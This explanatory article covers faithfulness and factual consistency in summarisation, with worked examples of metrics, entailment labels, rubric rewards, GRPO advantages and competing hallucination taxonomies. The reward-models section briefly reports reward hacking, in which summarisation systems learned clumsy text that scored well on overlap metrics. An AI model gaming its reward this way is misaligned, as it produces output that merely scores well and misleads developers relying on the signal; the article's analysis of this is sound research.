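# Faithfulness and factual consistency in summarisation, and their use as criteria for reward models

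## Background on summaries, rubrics and reward models

Faithfulness is a property of text that a program writes from a document, called the source or context. A summary is faithful when the source supports every claim in it. Researchers in automatic summarisation also call this factual consistency. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from factuality, which is truth about the world.

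The same requirement now appears in the training of language models. When a model answers a question from supplied documents, its developers can have a second model grade the answer, with "supported by the context" as one line of the grading sheet, and then train on the grade. (Research on how models reason uses "faithfulness" for a different property, whether a model's stated reasoning reflects its actual reasoning, and that is not the sense meant here.)

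### Summaries and word overlap

An extractive summary consists of sentences or phrases copied from the source. An abstractive summary is new text that may rephrase, merge and compress the source. Copying seldom produces a false claim, although a sentence can mislead when taken out of context. For example, readers may think "he" refers to the wrong man. Rewriting is riskier because any word can introduce an error.

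For years the usual automatic score for summaries was ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. ROUGE counts the words, or short runs of words, that a summary shares with a reference summary, normally one that a person wrote. The simplest version measures the share of reference words that the summary recovers. Suppose the source is "The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street library in March", and the reference is "The council will close the library in March", which has eight words. The summary "The council will close the library in May" gives the wrong month but matches seven of the eight words, so it scores 0.88. "Mill Street library shuts in March after council vote" is correct, but it scores 0.50 because it matches only "library", "in", "March" and "council".

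The summary with the wrong month easily gets the higher score. ROUGE compares a summary with a reference and never uses the source. A changed word counts as one mismatch, whether it is a filler word or the date.

### Entailment and its three labels

Checking faithfulness requires comparing a summary with its source, and researchers already had a similar task, recognising textual entailment. In the definition that Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) gave competing teams in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis) if a person with ordinary language skills and background knowledge can infer from the premise that the hypothesis is most likely true. The relation is directional, so a premise can entail a hypothesis without the reverse being true. It also requires more than a shared topic. One premise in their dataset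 reports that a digital rights group asked Italy's government to investigate Sony, which does not entail that the government is investigating Sony.

The main task in that competition had two answers, yes and no, so a hypothesis that the premise ruled out and one that it left open both counted as "no". Later datasets mostly have three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 labelled pairs by showing crowdworkers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asking for three new captions. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave these examples:

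- Entailed (definitely true): "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral (might be true): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradicted (definitely false): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

A claim is faithful only if the source entails it. A neutral claim is therefore unfaithful, even though it may be true. For example, the dogs in the photo may be puppies and may be chasing a stick.

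Labelling a claim "contradicted" assumes that it describes the same events as the source. Bowman and colleagues point out that "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same sinking. They tied each pair of sentences to one photographed scene largely for this reason. The assumption is usually safe for summaries, because a summary is meant to be about the events in its source.

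### Measuring how good a check is

Suppose a summariser writes 100 sentences, and the source does not support 10 of them. An automatic check flags 8 sentences as unsupported, and 6 of those flags are correct. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct, 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Its recall is the share of the unsupported sentences that it found, 6 out of 10, or 0.60.

Plain accuracy would be 94%, which sounds much better, but a check that never flagged anything would reach 90%. The Stanford NLP Group describes a more extreme case from web search, where normally over 99.9% of documents are irrelevant to a query, so a search engine could appear very accurate by returning nothing. There is also a trade-off between precision and recall. A check that flags all 100 sentences has perfect recall but a precision of 0.10. People usually combine the two into a single figure by taking their harmonic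 mean, known as F1, which stays close to the lower number. F1 is 0.18 for the check that flags everything and 0.67 for the original one.

All of this presupposes that somebody knows which 10 sentences are wrong. In practice the answer key comes from human annotators, and they disagree. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

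Here P(A) is the share of cases on which the annotators agreed, and P(E) is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Say two annotators each mark 90 of 100 sentences as supported and 10 as unsupported, and agree on 88. Random labelling in those proportions would produce agreement on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33, which is poor. Giampiccolo and colleagues report almost the same raw agreement, 87.8%, but a kappa of 0.75, because their dataset was meant to have equal numbers of yes and no labels, which puts chance agreement at only about half. Faithfulness data is often lopsided, so high raw agreement on it deserves some suspicion.

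Bowman and colleagues measured annotator agreement for each label, using a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Agreement was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, the label for claims that the premise neither establishes nor rules out.

### Reward models and single scores

A reward model scores another model's output, and the score serves as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes answers, and an algorithm adjusts it so that answers the reward model scores highly become more likely. Training usually also penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting version.

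Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models do the same job as evaluation metrics, since both take in text and output a measure of its quality. Researchers report a metric's score, whereas they use a reward model's score in training. In the 2010s they used word-overlap metrics directly as the reward for translation and summarisation systems, which learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. Because of this problem, known as reward hacking, a flaw in a score does far more harm when the score is used as a reward. A metric that sometimes scores a summary with the wrong month higher than a correct one will misrank a few summaries in an evaluation. If the same metric is the reward, training pushes the summariser towards whatever the metric overrates.

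Many reward models learn from comparisons. People see two answers to one prompt and pick the better, and the reward model learns to give each answer a number R such that the gap between the numbers predicts the choice:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time. The gap doesn't show why an answer won, which may be because its date was right or because it was longer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that models of this sort tend to rely on length, formatting and annotators' quirks.

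### A rubric reward, worked through

A rubric replaces the single number with a list of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and label each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge, which is a language model instructed to grade, then decides whether the answer meets each criterion, yes or no. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

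Let the context be a short notice with two facts in it: the Mill Street library closes in March, and borrowers should return their books to the Central branch. A user asks when the library closes and where the books should go. Here is a small rubric for that question, with the numerical weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*:

- The answer gives March as the closing month (essential, 1.0).
- The answer directs the user to the Central branch (important, 0.7).
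- The answer avoids claims that the context does not support (pitfall, 0.9).
- The answer takes no more than two sentences (optional, 0.3).

One possible answer is "The library closes in March. Return your books to the Central branch, which is open on Sundays." The notice contains nothing about Sundays, so the answer fails on support but passes on the other criteria. Its reward is (1.0 + 0.7 + 0 + 0.3) / 2.9, or 0.69.

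Other designs calculate the score differently. *Rubrics as Rewards* phrases pitfalls as things to avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives faults a negative weight and credits an answer for not having them, which here comes to the same 0.69. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a method for training a model on its own safety judgments, uses a plain average of the yes/no verdicts for the rubric part of the reward, which would give 0.75. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric rewards, also describes schemes that reward an answer only when it meets every criterion, which would give the Sunday answer zero.

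These choices determine how much an unsupported claim lowers the score. An answer that says only "The library closes in March" is fully supported but leaves out the branch. With the weights above, it scores 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76, which is higher than the fuller answer with the unsupported claim about Sundays. Under a plain average, the two answers tie.

Unlike a preference score, the weighted sum shows how each criterion affected the total. However, Gunjal and colleagues got better results when they gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall mark from 1 to 10. Training on that mark beat training on a 1-to-10 mark given without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. But a single overall mark doesn't show how much the judge deducted for a lack of support.

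### Comparing several answers to one prompt

An algorithm still has to turn rewards into training. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains an extra model to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from a merely average one. GRPO does without the extra model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the yardstick:

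advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, and every word in the answer gets the same push. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and *Rubrics as Rewards* sampled 16. With four answers to the library question, the figures look like this:

| Answer | Supported? | Reward | Advantage |
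|---|---|---|---|
| March; Central branch | yes | 1.00 | +1.29 |
| March only | yes | 0.76 | +0.26 |
| March; Central branch, open on Sundays | no | 0.69 | −0.04 |
| May; Central branch | no | 0.34 | −1.51 |

The Sunday answer's reward is almost exactly the group average, so training barely affects it, even though it contains an unsupported claim. If a second flawless answer replaces the one with the wrong month, the Sunday answer still earns 0.69, but its advantage drops to −1.23 and training strongly discourages it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how an answer compares with the others for the same prompt. It also notes that when the answers in a group hardly differ, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies their small differences.

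If the judge passes all four answers on support, or fails all four, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the mean removes it. So, at least when the reward is a weighted sum, a criterion affects training only on prompts where the judge's verdicts on it differ between answers.

Those verdicts depend on what the judge checks. Suppose the Central branch is in fact open on Sundays. A judge that compares the answer with the notice will still fail it on support. A judge that uses outside information about the opening hours may accept the claim, and the answer then earns 1.00, the same as the answer that kept to the notice. The same rubric line, "supported by the context", can therefore reward either agreement with the source or factual accuracy, depending on the judge.

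## Faithful to the source and true of the world

Checking whether the library notice mentions Sunday opening is different from checking whether the branch opens on Sundays. The usual terms for these two checks come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), who also had people apply both checks to the same summaries.

### The definitions

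Maynez and colleagues call a summary hallucinated if it contains a span (one or more consecutive words) that the source does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source count as supported. At this stage, an unsupported span counts as a hallucination even if it is true.

"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" divides hallucinations by where their content comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents terms or ideas from the source. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source does not contain. The paper's main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because Khan does appear in the article, but as the likely Labour candidate. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic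 because the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

Some hallucinations are correct. A third system correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article never gives the year. This is a factual hallucination, meaning information that is true but absent from the source. Intrinsic hallucinations can be factual too. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting the two, a summary that refers to "President Obama" is correct and uses only the article's own terms, but it goes beyond what the article supports.

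### Five hundred BBC articles

The human study used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. Each comes with a one-sentence summary, which is the sentence the journalist wrote to introduce the article. Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the test portion and collected a summary of each from four systems trained on XSum:

- PTGen, a recurrent network that can copy words from the source
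- TConvS2S, a convolutional network that also receives information about the article's topics
- TranS2S, a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) trained from scratch
- BERTS2S, the same kind of Transformer, but starting from a model that had already learned from a large body of general text

The journalists' own sentences brought the total to 2,500 pairs of article and summary. Three trained annotators read each pair, marked the unsupported words and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. They had strict instructions to ignore all other aspects of the summary's quality.

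In a second round, the annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether each sentence in the 1,869 system summaries with marked hallucinations was true or false. The researchers left out the journalists' sentences, which they presumed to be factual.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Hallucinated but true | Share of hallucinated summaries not judged true |
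|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.6% | 97% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.4% | 93% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% | 94% |
| BERTS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 7.8% | 89% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | – | – |

All the columns except the last are shares of 500 summaries. Between 73% and 79% of the system summaries contained a hallucination, and few of those were true. Maynez and colleagues write that over 90% of BERTS2S's hallucinations were wrong. Their detailed figures give 89%, since 73.1% of its summaries contained a hallucination and 7.8% contained one but were still true.

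The journalists' figure looks alarming because an introductory sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Such a sentence fails a test of support from the article even when every word is correct. The systems were trained on more than 200,000 pairs of introductory sentences and articles, so they learned to add detail but lacked the journalists' knowledge of the stories.

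The percentages are dated, since the four systems are from 2017 to 2019. They also depend heavily on the counting rule. Under the original rule, a summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked the same word. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a study of automatic consistency checks, reused the annotations but decided by majority vote whether each summary contained any hallucination. Under that rule, only 10.2% of the 2,500 summaries are faithful, compared with about 23% under the original one.

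The rule for truth was also strict, because all three annotators had to accept the whole sentence. One wrong detail was enough to fail a summary, however many correct additions it had. The summary that correctly included 2016, for instance, also named a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist.

### Seven sentences about a bridge

A small invented case separates the possibilities more cleanly. Here is the source:

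"The Alder Bay bridge opened in 1931. The council closed it on Monday after engineers found cracks in two cables. Repairs will cost £4 million and take six months."

The source contains one mistake, because the bridge actually opened in 1932. The bridge also carries the coast road, which the source doesn't mention, and nobody has resigned over the closure. Seven sentences that a summariser might write:

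| | Sentence | Faithful? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The council shut the bridge on Monday over cracked cables. | yes | yes |
| S2 | Repairs will average about £670,000 a month. | yes | yes |
| S3 | Four cables were cracked. | no | no |
| S4 | The bridge carries the coast road. | no | yes |
| S5 | The mayor resigned over the closure. | no | no |
| S6 | The bridge opened in 1931. | yes | no |
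| S7 | The bridge opened in 1932. | no | yes |

S2 contains a figure that is not in the source, but a reader can work it out by dividing £4 million by six months, which gives about £667,000 a month. S4 is an ordinary factual hallucination, a true detail from outside the source.

Faithfulness and factual accuracy conflict in S6 and S7. S6 is perfectly faithful because it repeats the source's mistake, while S7 is unfaithful because it corrects it. Several later papers have an example like S7. In *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context puts Google's founding in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is factually correct but unfaithful. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of hard-to-judge summaries, gives the example of a hypothetical passage that says water has a smell, which would make the statement that water is odourless a hallucination.

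The 2020 study would have handled both sentences oddly. Its second round skipped faithful summaries, so S6 would have gone into the final total of "faithful and/or factual" summaries without anyone checking the year. S7 fits the definition of a factual hallucination because it is correct and absent from the source. However, annotators were instructed to mark a summary as not factual if it contradicted the article, so S7 would have counted as false. The study's measure of truth therefore covered true additions to the source but not corrections of it.

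### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

In their survey, Ji and colleagues kept the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but stopped defining them by where the content came from. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it.

Many examples get the same label under both definitions, but S7 and S3 do not. S7 is intrinsic for Ji and colleagues because it contradicts the source, but extrinsic by origin because 1932 does not appear there. S3 splits the same way, because its four cracked cables contradict the two in the source and appear nowhere in it.

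Published examples conflict on whether replacing the right year with one that isn't in the source is an intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. Ji and colleagues give "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021" as an intrinsic hallucination, for a source that gives the year as 2019. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, discuss a summary that moves Ban Ki-moon's re-election as UN Secretary-General from 2011 to 2007, and call it extrinsic because 2007 is not in the source. The definitions split the other way on "President Obama", which is intrinsic by origin but contradicts nothing.

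S3 has a further complication, because the source does contain a 4, in "£4 million". Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, count a number as intrinsic if the summary takes it from the source and attaches it to a different event. By this definition, S3 is intrinsic if the summariser took its "four" from the repair bill and extrinsic if it made the number up, but a reader can't tell which from the sentence. A test of contradiction is easier to apply because it needs only the source and the summary.

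Other authors have redrawn the line again. Bao and colleagues use "intrinsic" for contradictions, but they reserve "extrinsic" for additions that are not factual and put true additions that a reader would accept in a separate class, "benign". Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark for language models, call an output intrinsic if it contradicts the input or lacks support there, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. These are the labels that the unfaithful bridge sentences would get:

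| | By origin of the content | By contradiction | By contradiction, with welcome true additions set apart | By any mismatch with the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3, four cables | extrinsic, unless the 4 came from the price | intrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic |
| S4, coast road | extrinsic | extrinsic | benign | intrinsic |
| S5, mayor resigned | extrinsic | extrinsic | extrinsic | intrinsic |
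| S7, opened in 1932 | extrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic, or benign if the reader welcomes it | intrinsic |

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) gives a fifth version, in which an intrinsic hallucination is one that a checker can detect from the input and output alone. This leaves it unclear whether S5 is intrinsic, because a checker can tell from the two texts that the resignation is unsupported, but not that it never happened.

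All four sentences are unfaithful under either column, so the confusion does not affect a simple check of whether the source supports a sentence. It does matter when comparing rates of "intrinsic" error between papers, or when writing instructions that penalise one kind of error more than the other. "Contradicts the source" and "adds to the source" are safer wording.

### Are true additions a fault?

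Everybody agrees that S4 is unfaithful. The disagreement is about whether a summariser should avoid writing it.

Maynez and colleagues think a summary can include information that isn't in the source, provided that the addition is true and makes the summary better. People who write summaries naturally draw on what they know. A good match report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience should reflect what that audience needs. Maynez and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this.

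Cao and colleagues argued more fully for tolerating true additions. In one of their examples, an article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and a system's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name help a reader who doesn't know who he is. To find out how common such cases are, they labelled by hand every name, date, number and similar item in 800 XSum summaries by BART, a pretrained model. Of the 2,838 items, 1,921 were supported by the source, 441 were true additions, 421 were additions that were false or that the annotators could not confirm, and 55 were intrinsic errors.

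About half of the additions were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues found that only about a tenth of even the best system's hallucinated summaries were. The results are closer than they look, because the first study counted single items, while Maynez and colleagues counted whole sentences, which a single false detail makes false. They also required three annotators to agree that a sentence was true. BART may have learned more facts than BERTS2S as well, and the published figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

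Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, found that 59.9% of the place names in XSum's reference summaries, which journalists wrote, do not occur in the article. Nearly a third of the missing names (31.6%) are one step away in Wikidata, a public database of facts, from something the article mentions. For example, one article reports a fire in Wimblington, and the journalist's summary places it in Cambridgeshire. The county is correct, and many readers will know it but not the village. A summarisation system had put the same fire in Oxfordshire, and a second model with access to stored facts corrected it.

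Honovich and colleagues make a good case for the strict position, which requires a text to be faithful to its source regardless of what is true of the world. They argue that this makes the task better defined, because judgements about "the real world" depend on the judge's knowledge, values and beliefs. The human study doesn't support this very well. Its annotators agreed more closely on truth (a kappa of 0.88 to 0.91) than on which words were hallucinated and how (0.67 to 0.73), although giving a single true-or-false verdict is easier than sorting every word into three classes.

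The argument is stronger in practical terms, because checking truth requires outside evidence, which may be missing or out of date. Cao and colleagues had to label an addition non-factual whenever they could find nothing online to confirm or refute it. Dong and colleagues note that Wikidata listed Joe Biden as US president, though he was not president when the news articles in their datasets appeared. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers treat extrinsic content with caution for this reason, even though some of it is helpful. They add that tolerance for such content is very low in summarisation and higher in open-ended conversation, where a reply also has to be engaging.

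Enforcing a strict standard mechanically can introduce errors. Chen and colleagues' system finds names and numbers in a summary that do not occur in the source, replaces them with others of the same type that do, and uses a trained model to choose the best version. It corrected the date of Ban Ki-moon's re-election, but it also changed Helmut Kohl's age at death from 87, which is correct, to 39, a number from the article. Among 95 altered summaries that two experts checked, the share that were faithful rose from 24% to 60% and the share with extrinsic hallucinations fell from 72% to 9%, but the share with intrinsic hallucinations rose from 2% to 29%. The fault lies more with the substitution than with the strict standard, since deleting Kohl's age would have met the standard without misleading anyone.

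The choice between the two positions can also change how models rank. Bao and colleagues had experts label summaries by ten models from 2024, choosing passages on which automatic detectors disagreed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth when only unwanted hallucinations counted against a model. It tied for seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too, because in 21% of its summaries the worst fault was a benign hallucination. The experts found it hard to judge what a reader would welcome. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.75 on the clear-cut classes but 0.58 when they had to separate acceptable, questionable and unwanted summaries.

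Much of this dispute is about what a summary is for, which no experiment will settle. On either view, a checker given only the source cannot distinguish S4 from S5, because the source contains nothing about the coast road or the mayor. Anyone who wants to permit S4 therefore needs a second check that uses outside information, and will let through some sentences like S5 when that check fails.

### How the words drifted

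Ji and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it described programs that usefully filled in missing detail in an image. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) follows its later history in work on text. Researchers in machine translation used it for output unrelated to the sentence being translated, and those in summarisation used it for content that the source does not support. Once people began asking language models questions without supplying a document, there was no source to check the answers against, and the word came to mean a fluent statement that is false.

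Bang and colleagues object to that last shift. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names the Tokyo games of 2021. By the end of 2024 that answer is out of date, but it matches the training data, so they class it as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination.

Papers also use "faithful" and "factual" inconsistently. Chen and colleagues describe hallucinations as "untruthful" spans, although their method compares a summary only with its source. In an April 2022 preprint, Dong and colleagues call some added names "faithful to the world knowledge", but in the version published that December they refer to factuality instead. Honovich and colleagues say they use "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably.

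By 2025, "factuality" was sometimes used to mean faithfulness. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for answers written from a long document, divides factuality into two kinds: factuality "with respect to given context", which summarisation researchers call faithfulness, and factuality with respect to outside sources and general knowledge. The benchmark measures the first kind and forbids outside knowledge even where it conflicts with the document. S6 would therefore get full marks for "factuality" on this benchmark, and S7 would fail.

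*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds that the term "hallucination" still has no agreed definition and that most papers report a single error rate. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), comparing results across benchmarks therefore partly means comparing definitions.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that every evaluation state the reference world that determines what is true, how much of that world the model has access to, and a policy for conflicts between sources of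 information. Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown, and an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false.

In the bridge example, this works well for the disputed year. S6 is true and S7 is false if the source is the reference and overrides everything else, and the verdicts are reversed if the reference is the world, with public records overriding the article. The additions are harder to handle. With only the source as reference, S4 and S5 are both unknown, so the mayor's invented resignation doesn't count as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their own summarisation example by adding a rule that the article is a complete description of the events. Read literally, that rule makes both S4 and S5 false, whatever the facts about the coast road.

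## How much inference and background knowledge counts as support

The bridge article does not give a monthly repair cost, but S2's figure of about £670,000 counted as faithful because a reader can divide £4 million by six. Few people would object to that inference. Readers also bring background knowledge to a text, however, and a claim that relies on too much of it comes from the reader rather than the source. The 2007 definition of entailment allows for a reader's ordinary background knowledge but does not specify how much is ordinary.

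### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a widely used rule called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). To test a sentence against a source P, an annotator puts "According to P" in front of it. The original sentence is attributable if a generic hearer "will, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm" the result.

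Many sentences have to be restated so that they make sense on their own before an annotator can check them against the source. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The annotator has to read this as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". If the reply is too unclear to restate in this way, it fails without being checked against the source. The source gives Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of release (November 1968). It is natural to say that, according to this source, he was 25, so the reply passes even though the source never states his age at the time.

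In a second, harder example, the source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the sentence to test is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must know that these three films make up the trilogy and must assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions, which the source specifies only for the first film. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a difficult case because people differ in what they know.

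The test doesn't depend on whether the source is correct. According to the bridge article, the bridge opened in 1931, so S6 passes and S7 fails.

No actual annotator is a generic hearer. Rashkin and colleagues used nine trained annotators in Hyderabad, with five judging each item, and told them to apply the test strictly, without assumptions beyond the text. The annotators agreed with each other fairly well on attribution, with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure, between 0.69 and 0.79 on four datasets. They agreed less with two of the researchers, with an alpha of 0.61 on 50 news summaries and 0.54 on 50 conversational answers. When the two groups differed, the researchers were usually stricter.

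Most of the disagreements about conversational answers concerned names. In a similar case, a system credited Ann Veneman with a university award, but the source passage called her only "she" and "Veneman". Three of the five annotators decided that the passage did not support the answer. The researchers eventually wrote rules about when a surname is enough. They also concede that annotators inevitably use their own world knowledge, and they leave anyone who uses AIS to decide how much of it to allow.

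### Six labels and a green jacket

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, object that the generic hearer hides real differences in what annotators know. Their benchmark, VeriGray, gives sentences that need outside knowledge a label of their own. In their notation, D is the document, E is knowledge of the world, and ⊨ means "logically implies". Knowledge of the language, such as what words mean and how people normally use them, counts as part of D. A sentence s in a summary then gets one of these labels:

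- **Explicitly supported:** D ⊨ s, and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D.
- **Implicitly supported:** D ⊨ s, but s is not explicitly supported.
- **Contradicting:** D ⊨ ¬s, meaning that the document implies s is false.
- **Fabricated:** D implies neither s nor ¬s, and D and E together do not imply s.
- **Out-dependent:** D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do.
- **Ambiguous:** the sentence or the document has several readings, which lead to different labels.

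A further label covers sentences with no factual content, such as an offer to tell the reader more.

The bridge sentences fit this scheme easily if we ignore the wrong opening year. S1 is explicitly supported, and S2 is implicitly supported as long as division counts as logic. S3 is contradicting, S4 is out-dependent and S5 is fabricated. Ding and colleagues' example of an ambiguous sentence comes from a summary in which a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports the sentence if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

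Their main example of an out-dependent sentence comes from an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. The article reports that in 1963 he set an age record as the youngest wearer of a green jacket, and that he received his sixth in 1986. A model's summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. This follows only if the reader knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, since the article itself establishes only that Nicklaus has six jackets. A golf follower may make the inference without noticing, while someone who knows nothing about golf cannot get the claim from the article. Under AIS, these two readers could both apply the test properly and reach opposite verdicts.

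To see how common such sentences are, Ding and colleagues took articles and summaries from FaithBench, Bao and colleagues' collection of hard-to-judge summaries. They added summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, for a total of 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students labelled the sentences, using web search to check outside facts and saving a page as evidence for each out-dependent label. Five language models then checked the sentences labelled neither out-dependent nor ambiguous, and the students reviewed every case where a model disagreed with their label.

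| Label | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | 13% |
| Contradicting or fabricated | 15% |
| Out-dependent | 9% |
| Ambiguous | under 1% |

About 6% of GPT-5's sentences contradicted the source or were fabricated, compared with 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for Qwen3-8B. Another 16% of GPT-5's sentences were out-dependent or ambiguous, so its error rate is about 6% if those sentences are acceptable and about 22% if they are not.

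The problem also arises in fact verification. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports that, of 1,749 items checked from fact-verification datasets, 9.1% were ambiguous and another 6.7% were mislabelled. Some items were ambiguous because they depended on knowledge that the document did not supply and an annotator might lack, such as the fact that H₂O stands for water.

### What the definitions leave open

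The H₂O example shows a difficulty with VeriGray's definitions. If "H₂O" is a word for water, the connection is part of the language and belongs to D, so a sentence that relies on it is supported. If the connection is a fact of chemistry, it belongs to E and the sentence is out-dependent. The green jacket could also be classified either way, since sports writers use "won the green jacket" to mean "won the Masters". Ding and colleagues have improved on the vague question of how much readers know by asking a narrower one about what counts as knowing the language, but annotators can still disagree about the answer.

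A bigger problem is that the out-dependent class is very broad. If E contains everything true about the world, then D and E together imply every true sentence, including ones that have nothing to do with the document. S4, the true remark about the coast road, therefore gets the same label as the sentence about the six Masters wins, even though only the golf sentence interprets something in the article.

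The "according to" test separates them better. A golf follower would say that, according to the article, Nicklaus won the Masters six times, but nobody would say that, according to the bridge article, the bridge carries the coast road. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) makes this distinction in its labels for unclear summary sentences. It classes a sentence as common-sense inference only if the inference uses at least one premise from the source document and an unstated premise that is widely accepted. S4 fails the first requirement. The golf sentence meets it, but whether the meaning of a green jacket is widely accepted probably depends on the country.

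Ding and colleagues also assume that D and E never contradict each other. The bridge article breaks this assumption by giving the wrong opening year, which puts S6 and S7 outside the scheme. If the definitions are applied anyway, S6 is explicitly supported even though it is false. S7 is both contradicting, because the article implies that it is false, and out-dependent, because public records imply that it is true. In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so D and E together would also imply that the mayor resigned, which would make S5 out-dependent too.

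The assumption does little harm if the documents are accurate, but it means VeriGray cannot show how a summariser or judge behaves when a source is wrong.

### Benign and questionable

Bao and colleagues had already tried to label the grey area in FaithBench. They use "benign" for unsupported content that a reader would accept or welcome, and "questionable" for content that is not clearly a hallucination and that people may judge differently.

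In a pilot run, Bao and colleagues found that many passages used European sports terms their annotators did not know. They inspected the passages and removed the troublesome ones, although the Nicklaus article remained. Even then, agreement among annotators working alone was sometimes as low as zero, but it rose considerably after the annotators discussed their differences. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the two grey categories need more work.

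Ding and colleagues criticise both definitions as subjective and support this by relabelling some of FaithBench's sentences:

- A passage about the 46th year of the Booker Prize became a summary about the 2014 prize. FaithBench's annotators all called this consistent with the source. Ding and colleagues call it out-dependent, because a reader has to know when the 46th prize took place.
- An article mentioned an explosion at a chemical plant in July 2013, and the summary called it the plant's last one. Two of three annotators chose "questionable". Under VeriGray it is out-dependent, because only outside information can show whether there was a later explosion.
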